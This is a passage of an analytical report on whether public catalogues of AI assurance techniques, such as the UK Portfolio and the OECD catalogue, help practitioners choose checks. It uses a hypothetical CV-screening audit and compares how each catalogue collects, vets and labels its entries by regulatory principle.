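# Do Catalogues of AI Assurance Techniques Guide Practitioners' Choices?

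## What assurance catalogues are and what guiding a choice means

A catalogue of AI assurance techniques is a public, searchable collection of methods for checking whether AI systems are safe, fair, transparent and accountable. The UK government opened one, the Portfolio of AI assurance techniques (the Portfolio), in June 2023. It consists of case studies. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, runs another, which also includes software, guidelines and formulas. Standards bodies and research institutes maintain more. These catalogues are intended for people who must check a particular system and choose among many methods, none of which is enough to answer every question about it. Whether a catalogue helps them choose depends a good deal on what counts as help.

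### The basic terms

AI assurance means measuring, evaluating and communicating whether an AI system meets stated criteria, such as a law, a standard or an organisation's own values. This definition follows the *Portfolio of AI assurance techniques*, the page on which the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) explains its catalogue. For example, an employer with an automated hiring system measures by counting the men and women the system passes. It then evaluates the system by comparing those counts with a limit set beforehand, and communicates by reporting the result to managers, applicants or a regulator.

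The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration's *Glossary of Terms* (2024) defines assurance by its result, which is justified confidence that a system operates "in a trustworthy fashion and as claimed". The words "as claimed" matter because nobody can check a system against an unstated claim. A claim here means a specific, checkable statement about one system in one setting, such as "Our hiring system passed men and women at similar rates this spring". "Our hiring system is fair" is too vague to qualify.

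An assurance technique is a kind of check, such as a bias audit, which examines a system's inputs and outputs for unfair bias. The UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024) describes a bias audit at a company that has built a system to sift job candidates. An outside auditor agrees the scope with staff, obtains data and access, and measures what the system does. The auditor finds that candidates from a certain area are more likely to pass, which is a warning sign because a home address can correlate with ethnicity, age or disability, and then helps the developers correct the fault. Other techniques serve different purposes. An impact assessment is used to anticipate a system's wider effects, and formal verification uses mathematical methods to establish whether a system satisfies a requirement.

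A tool is the product, document or piece of software with which someone carries out a technique. For example, the GOV.UK page *Document type*, which counts 75 entries in the Portfolio, cites a bias audit product that the company FairNow designed around New York City's law on automated hiring. The bias audit is the technique and FairNow's product is the tool. The OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* uses "tool" more broadly, for almost anything that makes AI more trustworthy, including staff workshops and standards. A reader who uses both catalogues can easily compare a kind of check with a product without noticing.

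A metric is a quantity that a technique computes, usually by a formula. For a hiring system one simple metric is the ratio of two selection rates:

ratio = (women passed ÷ women who applied) ÷ (men passed ÷ men who applied)

If 60 of 400 women and 100 of 500 men pass, the pass rates are 15% and 20%, and their ratio is 0.75. To decide whether 0.75 is acceptable, the auditor needs a threshold, which the formula doesn't provide and somebody has to justify.

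Standards can help with both the formula and the threshold. A standard is a way of doing something that experts have agreed on in a body such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). One example is ISO/IEC TR 24027, on bias in AI systems. The UK government lists four questions that standards need to answer for a bias audit: what "bias" means in this context, what processes the organisation has in place, how to measure bias, and how much of it is tolerable. It also says that "without standards we have advice, not assurance". Many of the checks now on sale would struggle to count as assurance by that test, because the standards for AI are still developing.

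A regulatory principle is a broad aim that policy sets and regulators apply in their own fields. Britain's 2023 white paper on AI regulation has five: fairness; safety, security and robustness; appropriate transparency and explainability; accountability and governance; and contestability and redress, meaning that people can challenge a harmful decision. Under the fairness principle, for example, AI systems should not undermine people's legal rights, discriminate unfairly or create unfair market outcomes. Such a principle states a result but not how to check whether a given system achieves it. Assurance techniques are supposed to provide ways to check.

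### Why the UK government built the Portfolio

In December 2021 the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), a government unit that later became part of DSIT, published a roadmap for building a British market in AI assurance. It spent the next year asking industry what the obstacles were. It published the answers in *Industry temperature check* (2022), and the case for the Portfolio rests largely on them.

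CDEI gathered its material in four ways. A minister hosted two roundtables in March and April 2022, the first for AI developers and the second for companies that sell assurance. CDEI and techUK, the trade association for British technology companies, held a symposium with presentations and workshops. CDEI staff interviewed people from organisations ranging from start-ups to multinationals. CDEI also sent an online survey to organisations in HR and recruitment, finance, and connected and automated vehicles. Staff then sorted what they had heard into themes.

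One theme was participants' wish for "concrete and operational guidance", in particular repositories, libraries or knowledge hubs that would display techniques and explain their relevance to a given sector. Small firms suggested a library of free tools. People in finance asked for a central repository, and people working on automated vehicles wanted help selecting and applying techniques at each stage of a system's life.

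The survey asked respondents to pick the three most pressing barriers to engaging with assurance techniques and standards in their sector. CDEI turned the picks into priority ratings, of which these bear most directly on a catalogue:

| Barrier | HR and recruitment | Finance | Automated vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lack of knowledge or skills | High | High | High |
| Lack of demand | High | Medium | High |
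| Lack of signposted best practice | Not identified | High | High |
| Lack of awareness of available techniques | Medium | High | Low |
| Lack of guidance | Not identified | Medium | Medium |
| Difficulty in choosing a technique or standard | Low | Medium | Low |

Lack of knowledge and skills is the only barrier that rates high in all three sectors. Difficulty in choosing, the barrier one would most expect a catalogue to reduce, rates low in two sectors and medium in the third.

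Neither result is strong evidence. The survey had 41 respondents across all the sectors, so an even split would give fewer than 14 for each. CDEI does not publish the actual split, though it says the recruitment sample may have been smaller. It also does not report the number of interviews or how it converted picks into ratings of "high", "medium" or "low". The ratings are also inconsistent within the document. Lack of awareness of standards is a medium priority for automated vehicles in the summary table but a high one in the table for that sector. Regulatory uncertainty has no rating in recruitment, yet the text discusses it as one of that sector's key barriers.

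The survey question also makes the low rating for choosing hard to interpret. Respondents had only three picks, so they would leave out many real difficulties, and choosing could be hard even if few people put it near the top. People also have to know of several techniques before they can find it difficult to decide among them. The categories overlap too. CDEI's explanation of "lack of awareness" in finance includes not knowing which technique to use on a particular system, and its explanation of "lack of signposted best practice" for automated vehicles describes a shortage of advice on which techniques to use and when. Both are difficulties in choosing, and both categories rate high. The survey is decent evidence that a few dozen interested people felt under-informed, but poor evidence of how much of their trouble lay in choosing.

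In *From Roadmap to Reality* (2022), a blog post that accompanied the findings, CDEI announced that it would work with techUK on case studies to meet the "notable desire for signposted guidance". Six months later, CDEI's launch post for the Portfolio, *From principles to practice* (2023), gave a slightly different reason. Participants had reported that even when they wanted to assure their systems, they often did not know what techniques existed or how to apply them, and the Portfolio would address this lack of knowledge. This small shift matters for judging the Portfolio, because in 2022 CDEI had proposed case studies as the remedy for missing examples of good practice, and training and sector guidance as the remedy for missing knowledge and skills. Case studies can tell a recruiter that bias audits exist, but it is much less clear whether they can teach the recruiter to read one.

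The Portfolio had other aims too. The OECD, which counts the Portfolio among its partners, describes it as a way to raise awareness of and demand for assurance services, and to help governments see gaps in supply. The launch post mentions an assurance industry that could be worth nearly £4 billion. The people CDEI consulted included sellers of assurance, who have an obvious interest in a public showcase. A catalogue might meet all of these aims without improving anyone's choice of technique.

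The skills shortage has continued since the launch. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) lists four barriers to third-party assurance, meaning assurance by a body independent of both the developer and the user of a system: service quality, skills, access to information, and innovation. The list omits awareness, but this tells us little about buyers because the roadmap is about the firms that supply assurance. In June 2026, techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026) still described a shortage of people with the right mix of technical, legal, ethical and sector knowledge, and the lack of an agreed competency framework. The Portfolio's institutional future is also unsettled because the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) announced the break-up of DSIT and the transfer of AI strategy to the Cabinet Office.

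### An invented example: checking a CV-screening system

A hypothetical company that has bought a CV-screening system from an outside supplier is in a common position. CDEI found that many recruitment organisations buy their AI tools, have little expertise of their own, and may assume that the supplier has done the necessary checks. Many participants did not know that they might have to monitor such systems themselves.

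The system scores each CV and passes the higher-scoring applicants to a recruiter. The company holds its applicants' CVs and the system's decisions. It cannot see inside the model, and the supplier updates the model from time to time. The HR manager must decide how to check it, and needs evidence for five claims:

- (a) men and women are selected at similar rates;
- (b) equally qualified candidates are treated alike;
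- (c) both of these hold for this employer's own applicants;
- (d) rejected candidates can get a decision reviewed;
- (e) all this stays true after the supplier updates the model.

The first two claims sound alike, but the first can be true when the second is false. Suppose 100 women and 100 men apply for a job, and 60 of the women and 40 of the men are qualified. The system passes 40 of each, all of them qualified. The selection rates are identical, so claim (a) holds. But the system has passed every qualified man and rejected a third of the qualified women, so claim (b) fails. The ratio of selection rates would be 1.0, which would not reveal the fault.

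Claim (c) depends on where the evidence comes from. The supplier may have good results from other employers' applicants or from computer-generated test CVs, and those results may not carry over to the people who apply here. To check claim (d), the manager has to look at the appeals procedure, and preferably follow a few real appeals to see whether a person with the power to change the decision ever looks at them, because no statistic about the system's outputs can establish this. Claim (e) is needed because evidence for the other claims can go out of date, as when a sound audit from March describes a model that the supplier may have replaced in June.

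### Four meanings of "guiding a choice"

The Portfolio could guide this manager in four senses. The manager might know that it exists, consult it, choose differently because of it, or end up with a better-checked system. Success in one sense is little evidence of success in the next.

Medicine offers a precedent, because researchers have spent decades studying whether doctors follow published guidelines. In a widely used model from Pathman and colleagues, a doctor must first be aware of a recommendation, then agree with it, adopt it and adhere to it. *Awareness, agreement, adoption and adherence to type 2 diabetes mellitus guidelines* (Widyahening, van der Graaf and colleagues, 2014) applied the model to general practitioners at a conference in Jakarta. Far more of them knew of the national diabetes guideline than used it. Of the 383 who answered the question about it, 340 (89%) knew of it,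 but only 124, about a third, said they had read it and put it into practice. Of the others who knew of it, 138 had never had a copy and 78 had a copy they had never read.

The steps did not always happen in order, either. For some recommendations, more doctors reported following the advice than agreeing with it, because a quick blood test was the practical option whether or not they agreed. A manager under time pressure may likewise pick a technique from a catalogue because it is practical, even if they are not convinced by it.

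Researchers can check whether a doctor followed a medical guideline because it recommends what to do. The Portfolio lists options without recommending any, and DSIT states that including a case study is not an endorsement of the technique or of the organisation behind it. Its influence is harder to detect than a guideline's because there is no recommendation to follow, and each of the four meanings needs its own kind of evidence.

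A survey is enough to find out whether practitioners know a catalogue exists, provided that it reaches people who have systems to check and not just people who attend assurance events. Some respondents will tick any official-sounding name, so the survey should list an invented catalogue among the answers to give an idea of how many do.

Evidence that a manager consulted a catalogue can come from search records tied to a real decision, notes in a procurement file, or the manager's own account soon afterwards. Raw page views are weak evidence because vendors, students and researchers visit too. Self-reports also need care, because a statement such as "We would use the Portfolio" expresses only an intention. *Design Process and Utilization of a Novel Clinical Decision Support System*, a study of software for treating nerve pain, distinguishes adoption, a clinician's intention to use a practice,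 from adherence, which is objectively observed use.

To show that the catalogue changed a choice, researchers need to know what the manager would have chosen without it. They could randomly assign managers to do the same task with either the catalogue or an ordinary web search, or they could record each manager's plan before and after consulting the catalogue. A manager may also use the catalogue without changing the choice. *Beyond the threshold*, on clinical guidelines, points out that a physician may consult a guideline and rightly conclude that it does not apply to the patient, so a study that counts only visible compliance will miss an appropriate use. Similarly, the HR manager who reads about formal verification and decides against it may have used the Portfolio well.

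Applicants would care about the last meaning, and testing it requires looking at the checks themselves. An assessor who does not know which managers had the catalogue could score how well each manager's evidence supports claims (a) to (e). Or researchers could plant known faults in a test system, such as the one that turns away a third of the qualified women, and count how many each manager's chosen checks detect. Without a test like these, researchers could not tell whether a changed choice was better or worse. For example, a manager who had planned to analyse the company's own applicants might find an impressive certificate in the catalogue and buy that instead.

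## How the main catalogues collect and describe techniques

The HR manager first needs to gather candidate techniques, and the Portfolio's search page is a sensible place to start. It has six filters: the kind of AI in the system, the sector, the regulatory principle, the business function, the type of technique, and whether the approach is technical, procedural or educational. The 18 sectors are broad industries such as retail and construction and do not include recruitment, so the manager has to look for "Human Resources" under business function. There is no filter for price, reported results, or how much access to the model a technique needs. Access matters a good deal to a company that cannot see inside its supplier's model, and the manager will have to check each entry for this information.

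### Types of technique in the Portfolio

DSIT lists eight types of technique. Bias audits, impact assessments and formal verification have already come up. The other five are:

- impact evaluation, which examines a system's effects after it has gone into use;
- compliance audit, a review of whether a company follows its own policies or the law;
- certification, in which an independent body attests that a product, organisation or person has met objective standards;
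- conformity assessment, which gives assurance before a product reaches the market that it meets what the supplier has specified or claimed;
- performance testing, which measures a system against numerical requirements or benchmarks set beforehand.

A bias audit could supply evidence for claim (a), that the system selects men and women at similar rates. A compliance audit might supply evidence for claim (d), on appeals, if the auditor follows some real appeals. No single type of technique matches claim (e), that the other claims stay true after an update, so the manager needs to repeat the other checks. DSIT has a table showing which types suit each stage of a system's life.

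The types overlap, since DSIT counts testing, inspection and certification as activities within conformity assessment. The search filter adds three types to the eight in the guidance: data assurance, risk assessment and "assurance warranty". The guidance does not define the last two. A manager who filters by one type can easily miss a suitable entry that carries a different label.

### Who writes the Portfolio's entries

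Organisations write their own case studies. They submitted the first ones through techUK's 17-question online form, *AI Assurance case studies*. techUK passed the answers to CDEI, whose staff would "sift and quality assure" them by their relevance to AI assurance, to trustworthiness and to the government's proposed principles. Relevance is a weak test of quality, because a badly designed bias audit is as relevant to fairness as a good one.

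Only six questions were compulsory. Submitters had to name the organisation, the sector, the category of technique, the functions of the AI system and the most relevant principles, and describe the technique in up to 200 words. They could skip the questions on benefits and limitations. techUK did not ask what the technique cost, what it found, or which alternatives the organisation had considered. Submitters could still report findings under benefits, where techUK suggested "provided quantitative evidence" as a possible answer.

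The form included questions about who would act on the technique's output and which other techniques the organisation used alongside it. Both answers would help someone in the HR manager's position, but the published entries examined below have no heading for either. Their headings cover background, principles, reasons for the approach, benefits and limitations.

The Portfolio opened with fourteen case studies, according to *AI assurance portfolio of techniques published by CDEI*, a note from the British law firm Burges Salmon. CDEI then invited submissions from all sectors, and Scott, in *Introducing CDEI's Portfolio of AI Assurance Techniques*, promised another batch for September 2023. In *AI assurance techniques*, an undated post for the same law firm, Whittaker counted 72 entries. GOV.UK now lists 75, so either few entries have been added since Whittaker's post or removals have nearly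 matched additions.

GOV.UK gives a count of entries but no date for the newest one. It also gives ten examples. Eight are from companies, including three from FairNow, and the other two are from a research institute and the Food Standards Agency, a regulator. GOV.UK does not explain how it picked the ten, so they are only a rough guide to who submits entries.

### What the case studies report

Resaro, a company that sells independent AI testing, submitted one of the more detailed entries. *Resaro's Bias Audit* concerns a tool that drafts school testimonials in Singapore with a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI behind chatbots. The testimonials support applications to universities and scholarships, so a tool that described boys as leaders and girls as kind could do real harm. Resaro gave the tool invented student profiles and compared the drafts for emotional tone, formality and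 choice of adjectives. It sorted the adjectives into seven categories of gender stereotype, such as assertiveness and concern for others. It then ran a regression, a statistical method for separating the influence of several factors. In outline:

score = baseline + effect of gender + effect of race + effect of the student's other attributes + random variation

The score might be a testimonial's formality, or the share of its adjectives in one category. If the effect of gender or race is statistically significant and large enough to matter, the tool is treating similar students differently.

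Resaro describes the method clearly but doesn't say whether the tool was biased. It mentions only two side findings, that a small proportion of drafts contained invented details and that the model had a poor grasp of local context. The main result is in Resaro's *Evaluating Fairness of LLM-Generated Testimonials*, a republished article by GovTech, the Singaporean government agency that built the tool. The GovTech team attached a range of student profiles to eight names, enough for one per combination of two genders and four ethnic groups, and generated 3,520 testimonials. It found no significant differences by gender or race in tone, formality or any of the seven categories. Most of the variation came from the students' other attributes. For example, when a profile mentioned a competitive nature, the draft was more likely to contain assertive adjectives.

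The two accounts also differ on the invented details. In the Portfolio, Resaro writes that product design and guardrails "subsequently addressed" both side findings. In the article, GovTech says it relies on teachers to catch invented details when they edit the drafts, and calls the problem "an active area of research". GovTech may have fixed the problem between the two accounts, but someone who read only the Portfolio would not know that there had been any doubt.

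The HR manager could use the method, because varying the name on otherwise identical documents requires no access to the model's internals. FairNow sells a version for recruitment, and OECD's *FairNow* reproduces its Portfolio case study. FairNow builds CVs from templates and adds details that suggest a particular race and gender, while keeping everything relevant to the candidate's ability the same. Any difference in the system's scores must then come from the added details, so the test provides good evidence on claim (b), that the system treats equally qualified candidates alike. FairNow concedes that invented CVs may be less varied than real ones and may not keep up with changes in who applies. These limits give the manager reason not to rely on the technique for claim (c), which concerns this employer's own applicants.

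Holistic AI's *NYC Bias Audits* (2023) is less helpful about limits. The company sells a platform for the audits that New York City's Local Law 144 requires of automated hiring tools. The platform computes ratios of selection rates and flags any below a "four-fifths" threshold, so it would flag the earlier example's 0.75. If a tool produces scores rather than pass-or-fail results, the auditor counts how many people in each group score above the median. The entry describes the method concretely, but under "limitations" Holistic AI discusses only uncertainty about who is subject to the law and how the city will enforce it. It does not mention that selection rates can be equal even when the system turns away qualified women.

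Three further entries describe something an organisation could use, but don't report what happened when one used it. *NayaOne's AI Sandbox* advertises a secure environment for testing AI models before buying them. *Assurance of third-party AI systems for UK national security*, from the Alan Turing Institute, sets out a template for a supplier and a government customer to record evidence about a system, and contract clauses that oblige the supplier to share that evidence. The Institute for the Future of Work's *Good Work Algorithmic Impact Assessment* is a process for involving workers when an employer introduces an algorithmic system. DSIT presents the Portfolio as a collection of techniques "being used in the real-world", which overstates what these three entries show.

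| Case study | Submitted by | Results reported | Limits admitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Resaro's Bias Audit* | Testing company | Side findings, but not whether the tool was biased | Access to the model; real users may behave differently; audits need repeating |
| FairNow | Seller of audits | None | Invented CVs may lack real variety and lag behind changes in applicants |
| Holistic AI | Seller of audits | None | Unclear scope and enforcement of the law |
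| NayaOne | Seller of test environments | None | Needs access to a version of the AI system |
| Alan Turing Institute | Research institute | None | Needs varied expertise and much organisational capacity; suppliers may withhold information |
| IFOW | Research institute | None | Does not specify how to select a good technical auditor |

None of the six gives a price or reports trying another technique on the same system. The sellers are not always worse than the research institutes, since FairNow is more open about its method than IFOW. IFOW gives only one limitation, which leaves the HR manager with the problem that a catalogue might have solved. The limitations the Turing Institute gives are the most useful to a buyer, because a small company can see at once that it lacks the staff to use the technique.

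The six entries show that DSIT accepts entries without results, but six out of 75 are too few to show how often results are missing across the Portfolio. Inclusion means that an organisation described a technique and officials found the description relevant. DSIT warns that it is not an endorsement.

Companies nonetheless advertise their listings. Enzai, which sells AI governance software, announced that CDEI had "featured" four of its products. The claim is accurate, but a customer who reads it in a sales pitch may well take it as a recommendation.

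### How tools enter the OECD catalogue

DSIT refers readers who want tools and metrics to the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* (the OECD catalogue). In its explanation of how the catalogue works, the OECD gives no total for tools or for "use cases", its term for accounts of a tool in practice. The catalogue is growing faster than the Portfolio. Between 12 October and 12 November 2026, the OECD added at least 20 tools, equivalent to more than a quarter of the Portfolio's contents.

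The OECD sorts tools into three categories. Technical tools include software for detecting bias or testing security. Procedural tools give guidance on how to run an organisation or a process, and educational tools train people or raise awareness. Of those 20 additions, 13 are labelled technical and the other seven procedural.

One of the technical tools, the AI Bias Auditing Tool, would suit the HR manager. It is a beginner's program, added on 4 November. The user uploads a table of decisions and picks an outcome and a sensitive attribute, such as sex. The program then calculates each group's approval rate and the difference between the rates. With the earlier pass rates of 15% and 20%, the difference is 5 percentage points. Holistic AI's platform would flag these figures, but a 5-point difference sounds small, so the manager could get opposite impressions from two listed tools using the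 same data. The program runs in Google Colab, an online service, so the manager would first have to check whether applicants' data may be uploaded there.

Much of the catalogue is further from the manager's needs. In June 2026 the OECD listed FlowMS, which analyses water meters to find anomalies in Amazon's buildings, and Amazon Nova Premier, an AI model that Amazon had evaluated under its own safety framework. Both are AI systems that somebody might want to check, rather than techniques for checking them. The same month, the OECD listed SegMate, a computer-vision toolkit for work on climate change. In August it added GovAI, the Australian government's AI platform, twice, once as an educational tool and once as a technical one.

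The catalogue is this broad because it is meant to promote the OECD's AI Principles, which include shared well-being as well as fairness and transparency. A system that saves water arguably serves well-being. The breadth may help policymakers looking for examples of beneficial AI, but it gives someone looking for a bias audit more to sift through.

Anyone can submit a tool to the OECD catalogue, whether or not they made it, and partners contribute tools in bulk. Some Portfolio case studies, such as FairNow's and Resaro's, reappear as OECD use cases, so a manager who finds the same audit in both catalogues has found the same account twice. The OECD's copy can also leave out details. *Resaro's Bias Audit* (OECD, 3 October 2024) omits the part of the Portfolio entry that explains the regression.

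The OECD also collects tools automatically from GitHub, a website where programmers publish and share code. A program retrieves AI-related projects, classifies them and submits them as technical tools. To limit the number, the OECD admits only popular projects, as measured by stars and forks. A star is roughly a bookmark, and a fork is a copy that another user makes to work on the code.

The OECD gives two different thresholds for this rule. It describes popular projects in one passage as those in the 99th percentile for stars and forks, and in another as those in the 90th percentile "for each AI principle". In a pool of 10,000 projects, about 100 would qualify at the 99th percentile and about 1,000 at the 90th. The two figures might be compatible if the OECD admits projects by their rank within each principle and most of those admitted also rank in the top 1% overall. It doesn't say whether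 this is so.

Popularity has some merit as an admission rule. Nobody could examine every AI project on GitHub by hand, and a widely copied project is more likely to have users who notice faults and ask for repairs. But starring a project takes little effort, and people star code they have never run. Older projects have had longer to collect stars, and general-purpose software has a larger audience than, say, a test for bias in British recruitment. The rule favours tools that interest many programmers, and the HR manager may need one that few of them have heard of. Tools that people submit directly are exempt from the popularity rule.

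For the projects from GitHub, ChatGPT fills in some of the descriptive labels, including the relevant principles, the purpose, the stage of the system's life and the intended users. The OECD says that a review follows "to ensure data quality", but doesn't say who carries it out or how many labels change. ChatGPT also labels metrics that the OECD collects from Papers with Code, a database linking research papers to software, but the OECD mentions no review of those labels. Labelling errors are hard for users to notice, because someone who filters by fairness won't see a bias test that lacks the fairness label and will have no reason to suspect that anything is missing.

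### What the OECD checks

The OECD says on the same web page that its Secretariat "vets submissions to ensure accuracy and objectivity" and that the tools "are not vetted or endorsed by the OECD or its member countries". *Submit a tool to the Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* says that the OECD will vet submissions before publishing them. In its legal disclosures, however, the OECD says that it and its partners "do not independently verify the accuracy, completeness, or validity" of what third parties provide.

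The most likely explanation is that staff check the entry but don't test the tool. They can see whether a description is complete, on topic and neutral in tone without running any software. This would explain the disclaimer, but it doesn't fully explain the promise to "ensure accuracy", since the disclosures also rule out independent checks of accuracy. Given this conflict, the manager should assume that nobody at the OECD has tested the tool.

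The OECD says that including a tool in its catalogue is neither an endorsement nor a recommendation. But at least one seller, Holistic AI, announced that the OECD had "accepted" several of its products and called them "approved tools".

The OECD holds a biannual review and says it will remove any initiative that has gone two years without an update. DSIT's guidance on the Portfolio has no such rule. GOV.UK records no update to Holistic AI's case study since its publication on 19 September 2023, so a similar rule would have removed it in September 2025. Removal would have been reasonable in this case, because the entry describes the law's enforcement as still to come. But age is a crude test, because a sound statistical method may need no changes for years, while a company can regularly update the description of a poor tool.

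### What an OECD entry contains

The OECD's labels come largely from a framework developed by one of its working groups and published in 2021 as *Tools for trustworthy AI*. The group wanted to describe very different tools under common headings, so that a reader could compare, for example, a piece of software with a code of conduct. On the OECD's submission form, the contributor writes an overview of no more than 80 words and provides at least one link. The remaining headings include type, usage rights and objectives, origin, scope, adoptability, and implementation incentives.

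These headings are reasonable for a first sort. The HR manager could use them to rule out tools with the wrong purpose or an unsuitable licence. But no heading covers evidence that the tool works, so two tools can look identical under the framework even if only one reliably detects unfair treatment.

Use cases could fill this gap. The OECD's *Submit a use case to the Catalogue of Tools & Metrics* asks for up to 1,000 words on experience with a tool, in a neutral, non-promotional tone. It then asks whether the contributor tried other tools and how they compare. This comparison question, which techUK's form lacked, is probably the most useful one that either organisation asks. However, the OECD's versions of the FairNow and Resaro cases have headings for benefits and shortcomings but no comparison with another tool, which is unsurprising because both came from the Portfolio.

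The OECD's list of use cases is as mixed as its list of tools. Some summaries report a finding, for example that a program called FairLens detected racial bias in an algorithm for predicting reoffending. Others describe a company's own practice, such as SAP's internal AI policy. The one entitled "Human resource management", which might interest the HR manager, is a sample scenario illustrating how a method called the Fairness Compass works, not an employer's experience.

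### Catalogues of criteria

The Portfolio and the OECD catalogue list options but contain no rule for deciding when a system has passed. Four other collections come closer to providing such a rule, to varying degrees.

The AI Standards Hub, which the Alan Turing Institute runs with Britain's national standards and measurement bodies, keeps a searchable database of standards. Its staff choose the entries, but committees at bodies such as ISO write the standards. A listing therefore means that a recognised body has published a document or is working on one. Some standards contain criteria that an auditor can apply, while others define terms, describe good organisational practice or help systems to work together. Khullar explains in *AI Standards Hub makes its AI standards available on the OECD Catalogue* that the Hub sends the OECD only published standards that focus on AI. The Hub keeps drafts,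 and standards on related subjects such as cybersecurity and responsible data, in its own database, so a manager who searches only the OECD catalogue will miss them.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) wrote its Playbook to accompany its 2023 AI Risk Management Framework. NIST arranged it by outcomes that an organisation should achieve, such as evaluating fairness and bias and documenting the results. For each outcome, the Playbook explains the background, suggests actions, lists questions for the organisation's records and cites further reading. The manager would learn that somebody must evaluate fairness, and get some ideas for doing it, but would still have to choose a metric and a threshold. The Playbook is voluntary, and NIST did not intend it as a checklist.

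Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority and the AI Verify Foundation published *Cataloguing LLM Evaluations* as a discussion draft in October 2023. It sorts existing tests of large language models by subject, from general abilities to safety and extreme risks, and recommends a minimum set that developers should run before releasing a model. The catalogue is more useful to the supplier of a CV-screening system than to the employer, because general tests of a language model don't use data from the employer's applicants.

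The AI assessment catalogue published in 2021 by Fraunhofer IAIS, a German research institute, comes closest to a procedure for reaching a verdict. It covers six areas: fairness, autonomy and control, transparency, reliability, safety and security, and data protection. In each area, the assessor first judges how much harm a failure could do. If the potential harm is more than slight, the developer analyses the risks, sets targets, documents the measures taken to meet them, and argues that the remaining risk is acceptable. For the CV-screening system, the developer would have to name the groups at risk, choose a measure of fairness and justify a target for it. Because the developer chooses the target, the manager would still have to judge whether the justification is sound. The procedure also depends on documents that only the supplier has.

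The following table compares the six collections.

| Catalogue | Who supplies the entries | Who checks them, and for what | What an entry contains | What inclusion proves | Options or criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Portfolio | Organisations that offer or use a technique | Government staff, for relevance | Description, principles, reasons, benefits, limitations | Officials found the description relevant | Options |
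| The OECD catalogue | Anyone; partners; automatic collection from GitHub and Papers with Code | The OECD Secretariat reviews submissions but does not independently verify them | Short overview, links, labels; sometimes use cases | Somebody submitted the tool, or it was popular on GitHub | Options |
| AI Standards Hub database | Standards bodies write the standards; the Hub lists them | The standards bodies' own committees | Details of a published or draft standard | A recognised body has published the standard or is developing it | A list of documents, some of which set criteria |
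| NIST Playbook | NIST | NIST | An outcome, background, suggested actions, questions for records, references | NIST considers the action worth suggesting | Outcomes to aim for, with optional actions |
| Singapore's catalogue of LLM evaluations | The two publishing bodies, from existing tests | The two publishing bodies | Tests sorted by what they measure | The publishers considered the test relevant | Options, plus a proposed minimum set |
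| Fraunhofer IAIS catalogue | Fraunhofer's researchers | Fraunhofer's researchers | Risks to analyse, targets to set, measures to document | Fraunhofer considers the requirement part of a sound assessment | Criteria, with many targets left to the developer |

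## How techniques are matched to regulatory principles

Once the HR manager has a list of possible techniques, one of the Portfolio's filters can narrow it by regulatory principle. For claims (a) and (b), on selection rates and on equally qualified candidates, the manager would tick "fairness". For claim (d), on appeals, the natural choice is "contestability and redress". Either search can find a technique only if somebody has already labelled it with the principles it serves, a practice known as principle mapping.

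### The principles used as labels

The UK's five principles come from DSIT's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, the white paper of 2023. Two of them, fairness and contestability, have already come up. techUK's *Ethics in Action* (2024), a guide to putting the principles into practice, explains the other three roughly as follows:

- safety, security and robustness: the system works without causing harm, resists attack and performs consistently when conditions change;
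- appropriate transparency and explainability: organisations tell people when and how they use AI, and explain its decisions in as much detail as the risks call for;
- accountability and governance: somebody oversees the system and answers for its results.

The OECD adopted its own principles in 2019 and revised them in May 2024. Five of them are statements of values, which overlap with the UK's principles but do not match them exactly.

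| UK principle | Closest OECD principle | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Safety, security and robustness | Robustness, security and safety | Very little |
| Appropriate transparency and explainability | Transparency and explainability | The OECD's includes being able to challenge a decision |
| Fairness | Human rights and democratic values, including fairness and privacy | The OECD's is much broader |
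| Accountability and governance | Accountability | Very little |
| Contestability and redress | No separate principle | The OECD puts it under transparency |
| No equivalent | Inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being | Only the OECD has it |

Because of these differences, a manager who wants techniques for claim (d) has to look under contestability in one catalogue and transparency in the other. The OECD's *Tools for Trustworthy AI* (2021), the framework behind the OECD catalogue, also has labels for human agency and oversight, which it took from the European Commission. It has others for five recommendations to governments, such as investing in research, but these recommendations have little to do with checking a CV-screening system.

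### One law, two audits and four labels

BABL AI's *Conducting third-party audits for automated employment decision tools* is a Portfolio entry about audits under Local Law 144, the New York City law that Holistic AI's platform also addresses. The client, not BABL AI, runs the bias tests, assesses the risks and uploads the documents. BABL AI's auditors compare the documents with published criteria, interview staff, observe some of the client's procedures and inspect samples of its data. They then issue a pass, a fail or a request for minor remediations.

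The entry names three principles and gives a short reason for each:

- Fairness: the main goal is to assess whether the system could discriminate by characteristics such as race or gender.
- Accountability and governance: the client must have a person or group responsible for managing the risk of bias, with the power to change things.
- Contestability and redress: a public summary of the results makes it easier for applicants to contest them, seek redress or ask for another selection procedure.

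The reason given for matching the audit to accountability is the most convincing, because an auditor can check what it refers to. The reason given for contestability is weak. A summary of results for whole groups might help a rejected applicant argue that the system is biased in general, but it would not explain that applicant's own rejection or identify anyone who could reverse it. BABL AI does not describe checking an appeals procedure, so the audit as described provides no evidence for claim (d), even though its contestability label matches the claim.

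Holistic AI's *NYC Bias Audits* lists a different set of principles: transparency, fairness, and accountability. The law requires the same kind of public summary in both cases, but BABL AI cites it under contestability, while Holistic AI cites it under transparency and accountability. If the Portfolio's filter follows the headings in the entries, a search for contestability finds BABL AI's entry but not Holistic AI's, and a search for transparency does the reverse. Both companies publish the results, so the difference comes from how they wrote their entries.

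The fairness label has the opposite fault of grouping two quite different services. Holistic AI calculates the ratios of selection rates itself, while BABL AI reviews tests that the client has run. BABL AI admits that clients can lie, hide problems or alter results in ways its auditors cannot detect. However, its method needs no connection to the client's technical systems, which may suit a supplier that refuses to grant one. The manager has to read both entries to learn this. Neither company grades how strongly its audit supports a principle.

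### Who assigns the labels

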